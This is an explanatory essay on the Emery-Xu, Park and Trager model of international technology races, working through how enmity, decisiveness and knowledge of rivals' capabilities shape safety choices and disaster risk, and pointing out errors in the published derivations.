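# Uncertainty, information and risk-taking in AI technology races: the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model

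## What question does the model ask, and how is the race set up?

In a technology race, rivals compete to be first with a new technology, and the winner takes most of the benefit. When the technology is dangerous to build or deploy, precautions lower the chance of a disaster but use up time and resources that could have gone into winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) built a mathematical model of such a race between two states. They ask how much safety each state gives up to win, and how that amount changes with what the states know about each other's strength.

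Learning exactly how strong a rival is could make competitors more careful or less. If one turns out to be far behind, it may stop competing, and the leader can be careful. If they turn out to be nearly level, each may drop precautions to get slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager described this puzzle in a plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in August 2022. They also observed that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research, which fit poorly with the existing theory.

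Research from 2026 is still divided on whether seeing a rival's progress makes a race safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, list knowing too much about a rival's progress among the pressures that make a catastrophe more likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a time, and they stress the importance of transparency. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the underlying models differ in whether firms can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously and can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting themselves, so visibility discourages sprinting. In the older work that Roussel and colleagues have in mind, each side chooses its level of precaution only once, so it cannot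 respond to what its rival does.

### The model of 2013

That older work is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and some upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the probability of disaster is then 1 minus that team's safety level, regardless of the losing teams' safety levels. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

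In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or all know everyone's. The danger was lowest when no team knew any capability, even its own. They presented this as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information. They write in the abstract that the danger increases with how much the teams know, but they qualify this in the body of the report. When the teams are bitter enemies, it is safer for each to know only its own capability than for all to know everything. When enmity is milder and capability matters little compared with corner-cutting, full openness can be the safer of the two.

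It also rested on two assumptions that Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the later article. One is that the best performer is certain to win. A team that is slightly ahead is then as sure of victory as one that is far ahead, so two well-matched teams have a very strong incentive to cut safety a little further. Real research is less predictable. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of graphite as a neutron moderator. Enrico Fermi was the first to use it, but the Soviets, who were behind, had already made the discovery and failed to apply it to their nuclear programme.

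The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. A loser's AI system might also do serious harm, as might a test that a lagging competitor runs during the race. The newer model drops the first assumption from the start. It keeps the second in its basic version and relaxes it later with a parameter γ for the winner's share of safety, which is the weight of the winner's precautions in overall safety. The old model is the special case with two competitors, an infinitely decisive race and γ equal to 1.

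### From AI developers to rival states

Nicholas Emery-Xu (economics) and Robert Trager (political science) were at the University of California, Los Angeles, when they wrote the article. Andrew Park, an economist there at the time of the 2022 draft, had by then moved to Uber. Trager has since become co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In the paper's 2022 draft, the competitors are "firms or states" and the prize is transformative AI. By Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's August 2023 manuscript, the competitors are only states and the prize is a "significant military technology", such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* online in November 2023 and in its tenth issue of 2024.

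The new framing brought the model to scholars of arms races, who had mostly studied rivals accumulating known types of weapons, where the main dangers are war and wasted money. In this model, the danger comes from the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that other recent models of races for new technology assume that all players know each other's research capability, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of the Manhattan Project or the Soviet biological weapons programme. The basic equations barely changed between draft and article, and they don't require the players to be governments. A reader interested in AI companies can treat the players as companies again, provided the payoffs below describe them.

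### Capability, safety and payoffs

Two states, i and j, compete. Each has a capability x, its given research strength, which reflects factors such as national income and military spending. Each state's capability is drawn independently from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and cannot be raised during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this last assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its military budget by much, an argument that is weaker for a race lasting decades.

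What a state does choose is its safety level s, from 0 to 1. Safety costs performance one for one:

k = x − s

where k is performance, the quantity that decides a state's chance of winning. A state with capability 1 that takes half the possible precautions performs at 0.5.

The larger the upper limit μ, the capability spread, the more a state's capability matters relative to its risk-taking. A state that abandons all precautions gains at most one unit of performance. If μ is 1 or less, capabilities differ by at most one unit, so a laggard (the state with the lower capability) can always at least draw level with a fully cautious leader. If μ is 5, two randomly drawn states differ by more than one unit 64 percent of the time, and the laggard then can't catch the leader even by abandoning all precautions.

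The winner deploys the technology. With probability s the deployment goes well, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster, which hurts both states equally. Each state values the three possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and deploys safely;
- 1 − η if its rival wins and deploys safely;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for enmity, which lies above 0 and goes up to 1. At η = 1 a state regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. Close to 0, it hardly minds who wins. State i's expected payoff is therefore

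s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

The first term contains the whole dilemma. Cutting s_i makes victory more likely and at the same time makes it worth less.

Roussel and colleagues, whose own model also has two states racing or pausing, argue that the cost of losing control of a superintelligence must be free to exceed the value of a safe win. A scale that stops at 0 allows for this, because only the relative distances between the three outcomes matter to a player who maximises expected payoff. Suppose a state values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9. If disaster is rescaled to 0 and victory stays at 1, defeat becomes 0.9, which is an enmity of 0.1. A state that dreads disaster far more than defeat is therefore a state with low enmity. An enmity of 0.9, the value in several of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, describes a government that finds losing the race nine-tenths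 as bad as the disaster. It is fair to question whether any government feels that way about a disaster on the scale Roussel and colleagues fear.

### How performance turns into victory

The chance that state i wins follows a logistic rule:

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Only the difference between the two performances matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, about 77 percent at m = 6, and about 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as assumed in the 2013 model.

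Decisiveness is low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas without knowing which will work, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that in AI, the gap between leader and laggard is likely to be more decisive if known algorithms plus more computing power are enough for progress, and that luck matters more if nobody knows which algorithm will work.

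Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the logistic form they chose lacks the usual diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. They reply that diminishing returns would not strongly affect states' behaviour because winning matters so much to them, and cite the United States, which spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA in the mid-1960s. The example shows that states will pay a great deal to win, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about how much each additional dollar achieves.

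### What the states know

A solution to the model is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own. What counts as a strategy depends on what a state knows when it chooses, and Emery-Xu and colleagues reuse the three scenarios from the 2013 model.

With *no information*, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, so each can only pick a single safety level. With *private information*, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, so its strategy is a rule that assigns a safety level to every capability it might have. With *public information*, both capabilities are common knowledge, and the gap between them is what matters. In all three scenarios, the states know μ, m and η, and neither sees the other's safety level before choosing its own.

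In the first scenario, a state does not know its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this condition, because organisations had a clear idea of their resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI was to build or which routes were most likely to work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the scenario as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state is likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology.

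This ignorance differs from low decisiveness, although both make the result hard to predict. In a race with low decisiveness, a state may know that it is strong and adjust its precautions accordingly, but it may still lose through bad luck. In the no-information scenario, a state cannot adjust to its strength because it does not know whether its resources contribute to progress. Either condition can occur without the other. At very high m with no information, the better performer is certain to win, but nobody can tell in advance which state that is. Public information tells everybody which state is stronger, but at very low m that strength has little effect on who wins.

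### One laggard's choice

A small example shows how decisiveness affects the temptation to cut corners. The leader has capability 1 and the laggard 0.8, both have a safety level of 0.5, and enmity is 0.9. These safety levels keep the arithmetic easy and are not an equilibrium.

The leader performs at 0.5 and the laggard at 0.3. At m = 6 the laggard wins about 23 percent of the time. Its payoff is 0.5 × 0.23 from its own wins plus 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.77 from the leader's, or about 0.154. If the laggard cuts its safety level to 0.3, its performance rises to 0.5 and the race becomes even, which raises its payoff to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175.

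At m = 1, the same safety cut hurts the laggard. Without the cut, it already wins 45 percent of the time, for a payoff of about 0.25, and the cut lowers that payoff to the same 0.175.

| Decisiveness (m) | Laggard's chance of winning at safety 0.5 | Payoff at safety 0.5 | Payoff after cutting to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 23% | 0.154 | 0.175 |
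| infinite | 0% | 0.050 | 0.175 |

The last column stays the same because two equal performances give an even race at any level of decisiveness. What changes is the laggard's chance of winning if it stays careful. In a noisy race that chance is good, so cutting safety would gain the laggard little, but as the race becomes more decisive the chance falls almost to zero and the laggard has little to lose by cutting safety. Cutting safety becomes the better choice once m exceeds about 4.8.

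At m = 6, the laggard gains only about 0.02, while the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent and the leader's payoff falls from about 0.40 to 0.265. The leader would not keep its own safety level at 0.5, because cutting it to 0.4 would raise its payoff slightly, to about 0.269. The laggard would then have to reconsider its choice.

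## How much safety does each state choose?

The leader, with capability 1, and the laggard, with 0.8, keep adjusting their safety levels until neither can gain from another small change. At a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, they stop at about 0.45 for the leader and 0.32 for the laggard. The leader wins about 60 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is also about 60 percent, up from 50 percent when both states chose 0.5. These cuts in safety leave the laggard's expected payoff almost unchanged, at about 0.155, but reduce the leader's by more than a quarter.

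### Two effects of a small safety cut

Suppose state i lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. In the races it would have won anyway, its deployment is now riskier, which costs it ε × P(i wins). In return it wins more often. Under the logistic rule, its chance of winning rises by ε × m × P(i wins) × P(j wins). Each extra victory gives it s_i in place of the (1 − η) × s_j it would have received from its rival's victory. The state stops cutting when the cost equals the gain, which happens at

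s_i = (1 − η) × s_j + 1 / (m × P(j wins)),

or at 1 if the right-hand side is larger than 1. This is a rearranged form of a condition in the proofs of Emery and colleagues.

A state is therefore more careful when its rival is careful or unlikely to win. The condition also implies that no state chooses a safety level below 1/m, because P(j wins) is less than 1. When the decisiveness m is 1 or less, each state takes every precaution whatever its rival does. The same trade-off produces the equilibrium in all three information scenarios, which differ in whether a state can calculate its chance of winning exactly or must average over what it doesn't know.

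### Both capabilities known

With public information, the condition applies directly. For two equally strong states it is easy to solve: each wins half the time and both choose the same s, so s = (1 − η)s + 2/m, and therefore

s = min(1, 2 / (mη)).

At an enmity of 0.9, two equally strong rivals each choose a safety level of 0.74 when m is 3, 0.37 when m is 6, and 0.11 when m is 20. These levels are the same whether both rivals are superpowers or both are beginners.

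When capabilities differ, the equations have no such tidy solution, and Emery-Xu and colleagues solved them by computer. They do have a simple limit as m grows without bound:

- the leader chooses min(1, Δ/η), where Δ is the gap in capability;
- the laggard chooses (1 − η) times the leader's safety level.

This is because the laggard can either overtake the leader or let it win. In this limit, the laggard can win by performing just above the leader, which requires a safety level of s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/η. If the leader chose a higher safety level than that, the laggard would overtake it, and if it chose a lower one, it would take unnecessary risk. The laggard stays right behind the leader at s − Δ, which equals (1 − η)Δ/η. It almost never wins from there, but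 the threat of being overtaken keeps the leader from choosing a higher safety level.

With a gap of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.22. The laggard could win only by deploying at 0.02, and winning at that level is worth the same to it as a tenth of the leader's 0.22.

| Gap in capability | Leader, m = 6 | Laggard, m = 6 | Leader, infinite m | Laggard, infinite m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
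| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 |

At m = 6, the laggard's safety level hardly changes as the gap widens. A wide gap makes the race safer mainly because the leader can be more careful and is more likely to be the one who deploys.

### Only one's own capability known

With private information, a state must choose one safety level, based on its own capability, for all the rivals it might face. The limit of infinite m is again the easiest case. Armstrong and colleagues assume that stronger teams also perform better, since otherwise a team would gain by destroying part of its own capability. The stronger state then always wins, so a state with capability x wins with probability x/μ.

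A small cut ε costs this state ε × x/μ, because that is how often it would have won anyway. The gain depends on how many possible rivals the cut allows it to pass. Suppose that safety rises by an amount a for each unit of capability. Performance then rises by only 1 − a per unit, so a cut of ε moves the state past rivals with up to ε/(1 − a) more capability, and its chance of winning goes up by ε/((1 − a)μ). The rivals it just passes are almost identical to itself and have the same safety level s, so beating one of them is worth ηs. Setting cost equal to gain, with s = ax, gives a = 1/(1 + η), and the equilibrium strategy is

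s(x) = min(1, x / (1 + η)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plot uses a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. At these values, a state with capability 0.38 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins 26 percent of its races, while a state with capability 1.33 chooses 0.7 and wins 92 percent. The weaker state takes more risk because it is unlikely to win, so a disaster is less likely to ruin a victory. Even the strongest possible state, at 1.44, chooses only 0.76 because it can't rule out a rival just behind it.

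For finite m, Emery-Xu and colleagues give a more general formula:

s(x) = min(1, ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η), with the integral running from −∞ to x.

F is the distribution of "noise-adjusted capability", which is a randomly drawn capability plus random luck that shrinks as m grows. The formula treats F(x) as the chance that a state with capability x wins. This is exact as m goes to infinity, where F(x) is x/μ and the formula reduces to the simple rule. At finite m it is an approximation, because luck acts on performances, which are closer together than capabilities.

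### No capability known

With no information, both states face the same problem and choose the same s, so each expects to win half the time. The cost of a small cut is then ε/2. Its gain is ηs times the average increase in the chance of winning, which is ε × [F(μ) − F(0)]/μ. Balancing the two gives

s = min(1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])).

The bracket is the probability that noise-adjusted capability lands between 0 and μ, the range of capability itself. When luck is important, many draws fall outside that range, so the bracket is small and cutting safety achieves little. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the bracket is 0.76 at m = 4. The formula then gives a safety level above 1, so both states take every precaution and the disaster risk is zero. The risk stays at zero until m reaches just under 5. At m = 7, the bracket is 0.86, safety is 0.93 and the risk is about 7 percent. As m grows without bound,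 the bracket approaches 1, safety approaches 0.8 and the risk approaches 20 percent.

Ignorant states remain fairly careful even when the better performer is certain to win, for two reasons. First, each has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster. Second, a small cut in safety moves it past relatively few possible rivals. Ignorant states all choose the same safety level, so their performances are spread as widely as their capabilities, over a range of 1.44. With private information, strong states use some of their strength on safety, which narrows the range of performances to about 0.68. The same small cut then moves a state past about twice as many possible rivals.

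A single state's choice of safety can vary widely with what it knows about capabilities. In the limit, a state with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, and 0.63 if it knows only its own. If both capabilities are public, it chooses 0.11 against a rival at 1.1 and full safety against a rival at 0.3.

A wider capability spread makes ignorant states safer still. At an enmity of 0.9, they take every precaution in the limit once μ reaches 1.8. More competitors make them less safe. The 2013 model allows any number n of teams, and with no information each chooses a safety level of μ/(nη). For five teams this is only 0.32, which means a 68 percent risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results for two states are therefore probably optimistic for a race with several serious competitors.

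### Enmity

Higher enmity (η) lowers safety in every scenario, since η is always in the denominator of the formulas. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals. The United States, they suggest, would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Or the technology may shift so much power that losing is dangerous in itself. In a race for a slightly better fighter jet, η would be low even between enemies, because the loser gives up little.

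The more decisive a race between equals is, the less enmity it takes to make it dangerous. Under the equal-rivals formula, two evenly matched states stop taking full precautions once enmity (η) passes 0.67 if decisiveness (m) is 3, but once it passes 0.25 if m is 8. At m = 8, raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 takes the risk from zero to 50 percent, and raising it further to 1 adds only another 25 points. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same steep early rise in their simulations of public information.

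How much a fall in enmity improves safety also depends on what states know. Suppose enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in an infinitely decisive race. If two rivals' capabilities are public and differ by 0.1, both become far safer, and the leader's safety rises from 0.11 to 1. If a state with capability 0.5 knows only its own capability, its safety rises from 0.26 to just 0.45, because it is so unlikely to win that even a small preference for winning makes it gamble. At any finite decisiveness m, however, safety under private information approaches 1 as enmity approaches zero.

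### When the loser's precautions count too

To let a loser's carelessness do harm as well, Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average,

γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level),

with γ, the winner's share of safety, between 0.5 and 1. With no information, the equilibrium safety level becomes

s = min(1, μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])).

The new bracket in the numerator measures how much a state benefits from its own caution. Its precautions make up a share γ of overall safety if it wins and 1 − γ if it loses. If it loses, they protect its rival's victory, which it values at only 1 − η. The bracket is 1 when γ = 1, and 0.55 when γ = 0.5 and enmity η = 0.9. Moving from the first case to the second lowers safety in the limit from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises disaster risk from 20 to 56 percent. At m = 4, where the base model has no risk, disaster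 risk rises to 42 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes less care. They compare it to air pollution. They say countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions because a larger share of the sulphur damage falls on the country that emits it.

When states know something about their strength, a selection effect also lowers overall safety. The loser is usually the weaker state, which is usually the less careful one, so giving its choices more weight makes the outcome less safe. This effect is small in the example with capabilities 1 and 0.8 at m = 6. If both states kept their safety levels of 0.45 and 0.32, moving γ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the risk by only about one percentage point. Instead, the leader drops to 0.30 and the laggard to 0.10, which makes the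 race exactly even and raises the risk to about 80 percent, so nearly all of the increase comes from changed behaviour.

Under private information, moderate enmity gives a weak state a new reason to be careful. It will probably lose, and its precautions will then protect a rival's success, which it values to some degree. The most reckless states are then moderately strong ones, which win more often. In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which every state of below-average capability takes full precautions. The case requires γ to be below (1 − 2η)/(2 − η), which is always less than 0.5, so it lies outside the range they allow. The incentive is real, but it is weak at an enmity of 0.9.

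The weighted average also fits imperfectly with the example Emery-Xu and colleagues use to introduce it, that of repeated tests such as the failed American satellite launch of December 1957. If two states each ran an independent test with a safety level of 0.8, the chance of at least one disaster would be 36 percent, but the weighted average gives 20 percent, whatever the value of γ. It leaves out the danger that a second test adds, so the model may understate the danger from a reckless loser.

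*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) links competitors' risks differently. In its model, developing the technology creates the danger, which depends only on the most advanced technology, so one firm can't end the risk by stopping while its rival continues. A lagging firm's carelessness does no harm until that firm takes the lead.

### Democracies and autocracies

So far both states have considered a disaster equally bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this too, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They state in Proposition 8 that expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, the worse the states consider a disaster on average. A race between autocracies is therefore more dangerous than one between democracies. So is a race between an autocracy and a democracy, because the democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival does.

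How a state values disaster affects safety through the same mechanism as enmity. A state with an enmity of 0.9 that values a disaster at −1 instead of 0 behaves, once its payoffs are rescaled, like a state with an enmity of 0.45. At m = 6, two equally strong states of this kind choose a safety level of 0.74, while two that value disaster at 0 choose 0.37. If one of each kind compete, the more cautious state drops to about 0.54 and the other rises to about 0.47. Each state moves toward the other, though the cautious one moves further in this case.

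This result depends on the assumption about democracies, which Emery-Xu and colleagues support with research showing that democracies take more care to reduce casualties in war. Other work on war gives the assumption mixed support. *Bear Any Burden?* argues that democracies limit their own losses, partly by choosing strategies that get fewer of their soldiers killed and partly by fighting far from home. But *Restraint or Propellant?*, which covers interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over fifty thousand noncombatants. Together, these findings suggest that democracies protect their own people more than they protect people in general. That might be enough to support the assumption when a disaster would hit every state equally. However, a government can't move such a disaster abroad, as it can a battlefield, and it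 may treat a small chance of an accident quite differently from the steady casualties of a war.

The proposition also assumes that how much a state minds disaster is unrelated to its capability. *Bear Any Burden?* argues that democracies generate more military capability than other states in wartime. If the same holds in technology races, the more cautious state would lead more often. Because leaders deploy more often, a mixed race would then be somewhat safer than one in which caution and capability are unrelated.

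## When does revealing capabilities raise the risk of disaster, and when does it lower it?

Suppose two rival states each know only their own capability, and then a treaty, a spy or a public test reveals the other's. In the model, this step moves the race from private to public information. The central result of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* is that the effect depends on decisiveness (m): revealing capabilities makes a disaster less likely when decisiveness is low and more likely when it is high. At a capability spread (μ) of 1.44 and an enmity (η) of 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6. In their 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues give the disaster risk on either side of it:

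| Decisiveness (m) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.1% | 31.2% |
| 7 | 44.5% | 47.0% |

The draft gives an enmity of 0.2 for these figures, which must be a mistake. At that enmity and m = 4, two states that know each other's capabilities both take every precaution, however large the gap in capability, so the public risk would be zero. The figures fit an enmity of 0.9.

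A more serious problem is that the private figures come from an approximate formula, and at these values the switch disappears without the approximation. Most of the reasoning behind the result is still sound.

### Wide gaps and near-ties

Whether openness makes a race safer depends on how close the rivals are in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this by holding one state's capability at 0.5 and varying its rival's, with a capability spread of 1. At an enmity of 0.9 and infinite decisiveness, the formulas for private information give a winner's safety level of 0.26 against every weaker rival, since the state can't tell how weak its rival is. With public information, the winner's safety level is 0.56 against a rival at 0, but it falls to zero against a rival at 0.5. Openness makes this race safer only if the rival's capability is below about 0.26 or above about 0.95.

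Decisiveness (m) matters most when two states are nearly tied. If a state wins with probability P, a small safety cut raises that chance at a rate of m × P × (1 − P), which is m/4 in a tie but only 0.09m for a state that already wins 90 percent of the time. With public information and an enmity of 0.9, raising m from 4 to 7 increases the disaster risk from 44 to 68 percent between equal states, but only from about 13 to 18 percent between states 0.9 apart.

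With private information, no state knows that it is in a near-tie. When deciding whether to cut safety, it considers all the rivals it might face, only some of which are close to it in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect risk to respond more slowly to decisiveness when information is private. As m falls, states that know they are evenly matched soon become more careful, while a weak state that knows only that it is weak keeps gambling.

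Openness has a further benefit if rivals can respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm's progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin*, they study firms that can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped. They find that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and poor visibility turns the race into a war of attrition.

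### The infinitely decisive race

The comparison is easiest to check when the better performer always wins, because Armstrong and colleagues derived exact formulas for that case in 2013. For two competitors, the disaster risk with private information is

- 1 − 2μ / (3(1 + η)) if μ is at most 1 + η;
- (1 + η)² / (3μ²) if μ is larger.

With public information, it is

- 1 − μ / (3η) if μ is at most η;
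- η/μ − η² / (3μ²) if μ is larger.

The last line is a simplified form of the formula in the 2013 report. These formulas can favour either secrecy or openness:

| Capability spread (μ) | Enmity (η) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 0.2 | 23% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 58% | 56% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 13% | 27% |

The stronger of two randomly drawn states has an average capability of 2μ/3, and the average gap between them is μ/3. When the capability spread is small, the winner's average safety level is the first figure divided by 1 + η with private information, and the second divided by η with public information. In the first row of the table, these levels are 0.22 and 0.33. As long as μ is no larger than η, public information is safer at any enmity below 1, because almost every state has too little capability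 to feel secure and they all take risks when capabilities are secret.

When capabilities are widely spread, the order reverses and public information makes disaster more likely. In the last row, a state that knows only its own capability takes every precaution once that capability reaches 1.9. Disaster is therefore possible only when both states are below that level, which happens 40 percent of the time, and the average risk is then one third. With public information, disaster is possible whenever the gap between their capabilities is smaller than 0.9. This happens 51 percent of the time, and the average risk is then 53 percent.

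As the spread widens further, the chance that both states are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability. If μ doubles from 3 to 6, private risk falls to about 3 percent, a quarter of its previous level, while public risk roughly halves, to 14 percent. Armstrong and colleagues gave this explanation in 2013, and Emery-Xu and colleagues repeat it.

The greater the enmity, the smaller the capability spread needed to make openness the more dangerous option. The spread has to exceed 2.47 at an enmity of 0.2, 1.67 at 0.5, and 1.44 at 0.9. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plot uses a spread equal to the last of these values to two decimal places, so the information hazard in that plot, which appears above m = 6, shrinks to zero as m goes to infinity.

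A measure that lowers enmity can therefore change whether openness helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a measure to the 2013 model: a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing the race is then less bad for a firm, because the winner keeps less. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize, and each regards a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then makes an enmity of 0.9 equivalent to one of about 0.56. At a spread of 1.44, the risk of disaster without the pledge is 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public. With the pledge, it falls to 39 percent if they are private and 34 percent if they are public, so openness now helps. Bova and colleagues also find that firms often have more reason to join such a pledge once they know each other's capabilities.

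### Slips in the published argument

Emery-Xu and colleagues state that public information is riskier than private information in the infinitely decisive race only if μ exceeds [(η + 1)³ + η²] / (3η). The formulas above give a square in place of the cube. At an enmity of 0.9, the printed version puts the threshold at 2.84, but the correct value is 1.44. The cube also appears in the 2022 draft and in the August 2023 manuscript of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so it wasn't a typesetter's error.

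Even with the square, the condition is valid only when μ is at least 1 + η, because it uses the private formula for wide spreads. It gives the right threshold for enmities up to about 0.62. At higher enmities, the two risks become equal at a spread below 1 + η, where the other private formula applies.

The explanation of why decisiveness matters contains another slip. Emery-Xu and colleagues present m × P × (1 − P) as the change in a state's chance of winning when decisiveness (m) changes, but it is the change when performance changes. In a tie, decisiveness has no effect on the chance of winning, since each state wins half the time at any m. They conclude that the leader's chance of winning falls rapidly with m when capabilities are public and close, but the reward for cutting safety falls rapidly, not the chance of winning. With that correction, the argument about near-ties stands.

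The corresponding argument for private information is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues put an average gap between winner and loser into the same expression and find that the result is close to zero when m is large. But a state that knows only its own capability cuts safety because it might face a close rival, and the average gap doesn't account for that possibility. At the plotted values, performances in the limit are so tightly packed that giving up one small unit of safety raises the chance of winning by about 1.47 units. In a public tie the figure is m/4, which reaches 1.5 at m = 6 and keeps growing. The two scenarios do differ at high decisiveness, but the incentive to cut corners under private information never gets close to zero.

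### Does the switch at m = 6 survive?

In the model, luck affects performance. But in the 2022 draft's proof of the private-information strategy, Emery and colleagues add luck to the rival's capability and then apply the rival's safety rule to the total, as if the rival chose its precautions after learning how lucky it would be.

This makes no difference if there is no luck, so the results for infinite m stand. It also makes no difference if all states choose the same safety level, as they do with no information. It does matter with private information and finite m, because performances are closer together than capabilities, so luck decides more races than the formula allows for. The draft is marked as preliminary, but the article has the same strategy formula and reports the same switch.

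Under the formula, for example, a state with capability 1.08 chooses a safety level of 0.70 and wins 72 percent of its races when m = 4, μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. But under the logistic rule, it wins only about 67 percent against rivals that also follow the formula. If it cut safety by a further small amount ε, it would lose 0.67ε and gain only about 0.47ε. It would therefore do better to choose a higher safety level than the formula prescribes, so the formula does not describe an equilibrium.

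An approximate numerical solution under the logistic rule gives much lower private risks:

| Decisiveness (m) | Private, by the published formula | Private, under the logistic rule | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| infinite | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The public figures need no correction, because they already follow from the logistic rule. Private information is now safer at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the ranking does not switch between them. The performances are so close together that a moderate amount of luck blurs the differences between them and greatly reduces what a state can gain by cutting safety.

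Decisiveness can still change which scenario is safer, but in at least one case the change goes in the opposite direction. At a capability spread of 1.2 and an enmity of 0.9, moving from private to public information raises the risk from about 28 to 34 percent in the noisy race at m = 4. In the infinitely decisive race, the exact formulas show that it lowers the risk slightly, from 58 to 56 percent.

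These calculations cover only a few combinations of values, and openness might still be safer at low decisiveness for others. But the example Emery-Xu and colleagues give does not support that claim. They present the dependence on decisiveness as a proposition, and the draft's only proof is the pair of numerical comparisons at m = 4 and m = 7.

### Is it safest to know nothing?

Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that no information is always at least as safe as private information. This is easy to prove for the infinitely decisive race. States that know nothing choose a safety level of μ/(2η), capped at 1, while the strongest possible state that knows its own capability chooses μ/(1 + η), with the same cap. Enmity (η) is at most 1, so the second level can't exceed the first, and weaker states choose even lower levels.

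For finite m, the draft compares the same two safety levels, but it uses the approximate formula for private information and ends with "Calculations reveal that this expression always holds". The conclusion is probably right. At m = 7 and the plotted values, the risk of disaster is about 7 percent with no information, far below either estimate for private information.

In the draft, Emery and colleagues support the claim that no information is also safer than public information numerically, with plots for m up to 20. They try enmities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at a spread of 1.44, and spreads of 0.01, 12.5 and 25 at an enmity of 0.9. They conclude that they can be "reasonably certain" the result holds everywhere. The article no longer lists it as a proposition and describes the no-information scenario as safer than the other two for much of the parameter space. In the infinitely decisive race, the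 exact formulas show that the risk with no information is below the public risk at every spread and enmity.

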